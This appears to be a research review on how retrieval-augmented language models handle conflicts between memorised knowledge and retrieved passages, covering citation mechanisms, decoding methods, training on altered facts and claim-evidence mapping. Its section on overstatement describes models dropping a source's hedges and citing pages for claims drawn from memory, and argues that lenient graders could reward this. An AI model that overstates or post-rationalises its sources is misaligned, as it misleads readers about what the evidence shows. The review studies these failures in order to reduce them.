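In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), models that received many relevant passages rarely answered from memory, although 2% to 15% of such answers remained even when every passage was false. Jeripity Venkata describes a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues in which models followed a false passage about 96% of the time. He suggests that the results differ because some false passages are more coherent than others. Swapping a name in a passage leaves other clues to the original answer, while a fluent passage written around the false answer does not. He did not test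 this explanation directly.

His own experiments show that recent models are still less likely to accept a false statement when they know the subject well. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered a question and then saw a sentence contradicting its answer, it switched to the false answer for 95% of the most obscure subjects but only 72% of the most famous. The figures for GPT-5.5 were almost the same.

Facts that change over time may be a particular problem. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that whether a fact changes was the best predictor of a model's resistance to the text it was given. This is a problem for search tools because people often search when a fact may have changed. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he measured change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry. But his questions were mostly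 about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and he counted edits to the whole entry instead of to the fact in question.

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that make it rely on memory or on the source text. They have focused on attention heads, components that determine which earlier words the model draws on. Turning down a single "memory head" is an unreliable remedy. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes experiments in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict between memory and source changed slightly.

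### How a model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found signs that Llama 3.1 8B chooses its citations by a simpler method than tracking where each claim came from. If so, a citation may not show whether the model used the page. The researchers asked the model short questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an unrelated one. They told it to cite the document only for information it had taken from it.

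The researchers then used activation patching, which works as follows.

1. Record the model's internal values in both runs.
2. Copy the values at one location from one run into the other.
3. Measure how this changes the model's preference between starting a citation and ending the sentence.

The result is a score:

score = (patched preference − preference with the unrelated document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the unrelated document)

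When the researchers copy values from the relevant run into the unrelated one, a score of 1 means the copied values fully restore the citation, and 0 means they have no effect.

The word "Uganda" in the question was especially important. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the internal values at that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. The model seems to mark the name as one it has already seen in the document. Many other components then contribute to the decision to cite. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but no single head could restore most of it.

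van Dort and Heuss had expected the model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", to be decisive, because a citation that reflects reliance should depend on how the model produced the answer. It was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that citing can run alongside answering as a separate process. This is an inference, since they did not trace how the model produces the answer, and the two processes may overlap.

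The evidence that the model uses a shallow cue is also limited, because the unrelated documents had the same kind of sentence about a different subject. Matching the name was therefore enough to tell the documents apart. A document that mentioned Uganda without naming its capital would have been a better test. Still, the result fits the experiment by Wallat and colleagues in which Command R+ cited a passage about Nixon after they added the words "Carl Weathers" to it.

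Amplifying the model components involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and had little effect on the answers. Weakening a set of these components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On 6,808 harder questions that required several documents, amplification raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. These adjustments change when the model cites but not where it gets its answers, so they could just as easily add a citation to a claim the model drew from memory.

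### Telling the model which source to use

The easiest remedy is to change the model's instructions. Jeripity Venkata gave five models 100 questions, each with a document that gave a false answer. When told to use only the document, all five repeated the false answer almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the document in only 6% to 12% of cases, but Llama 4 Maverick still followed it in 51% and DeepSeek V3 in 71%.

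Leading models can therefore answer from either the page or memory on request, at least for short answers. But a single sentence leaves little to misread, and the test did not ask for citations, so it doesn't show that an instruction would keep extra details from memory out of a long answer.

Another prompt presents the passage as a narrator's statement and asks for the narrator's view, much like the "according to" test. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tried it on Llama 3.1 8B in *FaithfulRAG*. Accuracy rose from 69.5% to 73.4% on altered passages from the question set SQuAD, and from 95.2% to 96.0% on unaltered ones.

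### Amplifying what the page adds

Context-aware decoding changes how the model chooses each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, had the model predict the next word twice, once with the document and once without. If *p*(with) and *p*(without) are a word's probabilities in the two cases, its new score is

*p*(with) × [*p*(with) ÷ *p*(without)]^α

The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. The setting α controls the strength of the contrast, and α = 0 gives the ordinary prediction.

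In one example, the document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but an older model still answers "Two" when asked how many times the country has won. The invented probabilities below show how the method could correct this when α = 1.

| Next word | With the document | Without it | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 80% | 0.50² ÷ 0.80 = 0.31 | 16% |
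| Three | 40% | 10% | 0.40² ÷ 0.10 = 1.60 | 80% |
| Four | 10% | 10% | 0.10² ÷ 0.10 = 0.10 | 5% |

"Three" wins because the document made it four times as likely. The same arithmetic can also give a nonsensical word a high score. A word with a probability of 0.1% with the document and 0.0001% without it would score 1.0, well above "Two". *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such methods need a limit on which words are eligible, so that a word with a very low probability can't win this way.

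The method raised LLaMA 30B's accuracy on altered passages from 9.6% to 37.7%. It also improved the factual consistency of summaries. For example, the ordinary summary of an Irish actor's obituary gave his age as 82, which was not in the article. The summary produced with the method left his age out.

In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) retested the method on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. It still helped when a passage contradicted the model's memory, but it made some correct answers wrong. They traced part of the problem to the comparison prompt. That prompt omits the passage, so the instruction to use the passage has to be rewritten too, and the method amplifies the combined effect of both changes.

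They therefore separated the two. One comparison prompt keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it and use its own knowledge. The other keeps the instruction but substitutes a passage from another question. If ℓ is the logarithm of a word's probability under the full prompt, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms under these two alternatives, the word's score is

ℓ + 1.0 × (ℓ − ℓ₁) + 0.5 × (ℓ − ℓ₂)

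The instruction gets the larger weight because it matters mainly when page and memory conflict. Strengthening it does little harm when they agree.

| Method | Change on altered passages | Change on ordinary passages | Right answers spoiled on ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | +7.8 points | −2.1 points | 7.1% |
| Separate contrasts | +7.2 points | +0.8 points | 3.7% |

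The new version keeps most of the gain without the loss in accuracy, but it needs three predictions for every word instead of one. Both methods require access to the model's probabilities, so usually only the company that runs the model or a user of an open model can use them.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) avoids spoiling right answers in a different way. If the model is confident without the passage, the system keeps that answer. If the model is confident only with the passage, the system uses the ordinary prediction. It applies the contrast only when the model is uncertain both with and without the passage, which the paper finds is rare. Keeping confident answers from memory is sensible for accuracy but risky for citations, because such answers produce post-rationalised citations.

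### Training on altered facts

Another approach is to train the model on passages that contradict what it has already learned, so that it must use the passages to answer correctly. Longpre and colleagues did this by adding altered passages equal to a quarter of their original training set.

| Test questions | Memorisation ratio | Accuracy on unaltered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
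| New, with familiar answers | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| New, with unfamiliar answers | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| News questions from another dataset | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

The model got worse at answering questions it had seen in training, where memory had helped, and better at answering new ones, which matter more for a search tool.

Ju and colleagues have built a much larger training set of this kind, with 99,094 examples. A program finds the name, date or number that answers a question, replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type, and runs automatic checks. In one altered passage, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes to someone called Kiyomori instead of Saint Bernadette. The researchers have not yet trained a model on the data, so nobody knows how much it would help.

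Some of the examples could make the model worse. In one, the program turned Chicago into "Amritsar, Illinois", home of the "Amritsar White Sox", and a model that learns to accept this may become less able to spot an unreliable page. In another example printed in the paper, the altered passage still names the Maldives although the expected answer is Sri Lanka. This may be only a slip in the paper, but if the dataset contains it too, the model would learn to give an answer that isn't in the passage. The published audit found no such errors in the 200 examples it checked, but it covered only the SQuAD half of the data, and this example comes from the other half.

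The data also covers only names, dates and numbers. A model can learn from it to copy a name such as "Kiyomori", but none of it is designed to teach the difference between "may prevent" and "prevents".

### Less memory, more misreading

A model that follows the passage more closely may still misread it. Zhang and colleagues divided the errors on altered passages into two kinds. In a memory error, the model gives the answer it had already learned instead of the one in the passage. In a misreading, it uses the passage rather than its memory but takes the wrong information from it. The table shows both kinds of error for SQuAD and for MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

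| Method | MuSiQue: memory errors | MuSiQue: misreadings | SQuAD: memory errors | SQuAD: misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Prompt to follow the passage | 9.0% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Modified decoding | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 16.4% |

On average, memory errors fell by 6.4 points and misreadings rose by 6.7. (The paper's text swaps these two figures.) Zhang and colleagues argue that suppressing a model's knowledge weakens its ability to understand what it reads. A less worrying explanation is that each wrong answer can count as only one kind of error, so some of the new misreadings may come from passages the model would have misunderstood before if it hadn't answered from memory.

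Both explanations could be partly right. Context-aware decoding lowered accuracy on unaltered SQuAD passages from 95.2% to 91.1%, which suggests it does real damage. On altered passages and current-affairs questions, it raised overall accuracy in seven of the paper's twelve comparisons with ordinary RAG and lowered it in five.

FaithfulRAG, the system that gives the paper its name, brings the model's memory into the open instead of suppressing it.

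1. The model lists what it would need to know to answer the question, writes a short text from memory and extracts the facts from it.
2. A program compares these facts with sections of the retrieved document and selects the most similar ones. These are the places where page and memory are most likely to agree or conflict.
3. The model drafts an answer from those sections, judges whether they are sufficient, adds material from the rest of the document if necessary, and reasons its way to a final answer.

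With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on altered passages rose from 67.8% to 79.9% for MuSiQue and from 69.5% to 86.3% for SQuAD. Accuracy on unaltered passages also rose by more than a point for both. FaithfulRAG reduced memory errors by 6.8 points and misreadings by 1.6. Its gains over ordinary RAG ranged from 2.8 to 24.8 points across three models and four sets of questions.

Removing either of the two steps that draw out the model's memory lowered accuracy by only one or two points, while removing the final reasoning stage lowered it by 22. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having the model think carefully about the passage. The system calls the model several times for each question, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on short answers without citations. As with the other remedies for reliance on memory, tests show that it can make a model follow a page that contradicts its memory, but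 not that the model relies on the page when the two agree.

### Why do models overstate their sources?

The cause of overstatement is less clear. Shortening a text means leaving something out, and qualifications are easy to cut. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models that Belem and colleagues tested also removed hedges when they only had to paraphrase a single sentence.

Models may also have learned to overstate from their training text, which includes press releases and news stories that exaggerate research. Another possible cause is the later stage of training that rewards answers people or other models prefer. If raters like firm, readable answers, this stage will favour them. Search Arena's users were more likely to vote for answers with more citations, even irrelevant ones, so user preferences are a poor guide to citation quality. This doesn't prove that training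 on preferences causes overstatement. When writing news, GPT-5.4 toned down scientific findings more often than it strengthened them, so whatever the cause is, it doesn't push every model towards overstatement on every task.

Rewarding a model for well-supported citations works only as well as the checker detects unsupported claims. In tests by Chen, Chen and colleagues, removing a hedge changed a judge's verdict only 21% of the time. Suppose such a judge gives a model in training 1 point for a claim it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. Dropping "may" would lower the model's score by 0.21 points on average. If raters' preference for firmer sentences added more than that, training would teach the model to drop the hedge.

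Rewarding a model for citing sources that support its claims also does not make it base its answers on those sources. A model that answers from memory and then finds a page that agrees would still receive the full reward.

### Quoting first and revising afterwards

A system can select quotations first, then write each claim from a particular one. It then has the original wording available as it writes, and the reader has a short passage to check. The research system AI-Q got better citation scores when Hirsch and colleagues replaced its notes with extracts from the cited pages. But those scores measure only whether the sources support the claims, so they don't show whether the system kept more hedges or relied less on memory.

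A model can quote a source and still make a claim that the quotation doesn't support. In *Verifiable by Construction*, models often went beyond the passages they quoted from clinical guidelines. Quotations do make these errors easier to spot, because a reader can compare the claim with the quoted passage instead of searching a whole guideline.

With revision, the system drafts an answer first, then checks each claim against the evidence and rewrites or deletes those that fail. For example, a checker might find "Calvorin prevents migraines in adults" too strong for the abstract, and the model would restore "may" and "some". The result depends heavily on the checker. One as strict as GPT-OSS-120B would delete many sound claims, while a more lenient one would let more bad claims through.

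Deleting unsupported claims can also make a score misleading. If an answer has ten claims and six are supported, removing the other four raises the supported share from 60% to 100%, even if one of the four was the answer to the user's question. A fair test of revision would also measure how much useful information remains.

Revising a claim drawn from memory to match a page can make the claim well supported, but it doesn't change where the claim came from. Revision is therefore better suited to overstatement and drift, where the aim is to bring the wording back to the source, than to post-rationalised citations, where the model finds a source for a claim it has already made.

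### Keeping the source's uncertainty

Asking for accuracy does not reliably prevent overstatement, since Peters and Chin-Yee found that it made some models generalise more. Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026), in *I Don't Know*, instead asked models to be honest about how certain they were. Their system, CERTA, can also give the model a score for how closely the question matches the retrieved text. Another version adds scores for how closely the answer matches the text and the question, then has the model answer again.

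Researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Mistral Small 3.1 on 30 questions, pairing each in turn with a relevant, an incomplete and an irrelevant text, for 90 items in all. Many of the questions had no objective answer, such as whether witty jokes are better than slapstick.

| Version | "I don't know" answers, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 106 |
| Request for honesty about certainty | 124 |
| Request plus one score | 149 |
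| Request plus three scores and a second attempt | 142 |

(The paper gives the total as 240, but 90 items and two models make 180.)

The extra caution was often appropriate. Asked the meaning of life, GPT-4.1 answered confidently under ordinary RAG and replied "I don't know" when asked to be honest about its certainty. But even when the text was relevant, it gave a definite answer to only 12 of 30 questions with one score, compared with 22 under ordinary RAG. The more elaborate version had no clear advantage over the one-score version.

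CERTA addresses the model's uncertainty, not the source's. A model can have high confidence that a page describes calvorin as something that *may* prevent migraines, but a faithful answer still has to include the page's uncertainty. CERTA's scores would not help much with that, because they measure similarity in meaning between two texts, and "calvorin prevents migraines" is very similar to "calvorin may prevent migraines". Di Scala and colleagues did not test whether the answers kept hedges from the text.

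A more direct approach would be to treat the hedge as part of the claim and keep it at every stage. The checker RT4CHART keeps hedges when it splits an answer into claims. A system that writes from notes could do the same by recording each finding's certainty, population and type of evidence. With "40 adults, 12 weeks, may prevent" in the notes, the writer would have to drop those details deliberately instead of losing them in a paraphrase.

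### Linking each claim to its evidence

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that each report from a research agent come with a map connecting sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each link would show whether one item supports, contradicts, refines or depends on another, and support links would also have a strength from 0 to 1. The map would supplement a list of the agent's searches, which shows what the agent did but not why it thought a particular passage justified a particular claim.

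Their proposal includes four measures.

| Measure | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of claims that a reader can trace all the way to a source | 8 of 10 claims: 80% |
| Soundness | Share of citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough | 9 of 12 citations: 75% |
| Transparency about contradictions | Share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses | 1 of 2 conflicts: 50% |
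| Effort | Average time an expert needs to check a claim | 3 minutes |

Measuring whether answers disclose contradictions would help, because ordinary citation scores don't penalise an answer that cites one study accurately and ignores another that disagrees. But the measure counts only conflicts among the sources the agent found, so it would not have exposed the citation bias Greenberg documented if the agent's search had missed the unfavourable papers.

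Rasheed and colleagues argue that better models will not make such records unnecessary, because users would still need to know which source supports which claim even if every claim were correct. They accept that maintaining the maps takes resources but argue that checking reports by hand takes more, and that automatic checks could take milliseconds per claim. These arguments are reasonable, but the paper is a proposal. Its comparison of a conventional report with a fully traceable one, in which soundness rises from 0.25 to 1, is an illustration, not a test of a working system.

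The links would also be only as reliable as whatever produces them. The illustration uses an NLI model to score support and accepts anything above 0.5. If such a model gave "calvorin prevents migraines" a score of 0.7, the overstatement would be accepted. An agent's own account of its reasoning can also be post-rationalised, just as a citation can. Recording which passages the agent had read when it wrote each sentence would at least rule out pages it opened later. Showing that a passage influenced the claim would still require a test, such as removing or altering the passage.

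### What AI companies use

Some of these ideas have reached commercial products, though companies rarely publish enough to show how much each one helps. According to Rasheed and colleagues, OpenAI trains its research agent by reinforcement learning, with other models grading its work, and uses a smaller model to review the agent's reasoning. Rasheed and colleagues don't say whether the graders penalise the agent for dropping a source's hedge. Anthropic's web search tool returns extracts from its sources, which developers can quote beside each claim.

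*DeepTRACE* found a gap between GPT-5's deep research and its ordinary web search, which suggests that design affects these errors, but the two products differ in too many ways to show which change helped. More reasoning alone does not reliably reduce errors. In CiteTrace, it was associated with fewer failures for Perplexity but not for xAI.
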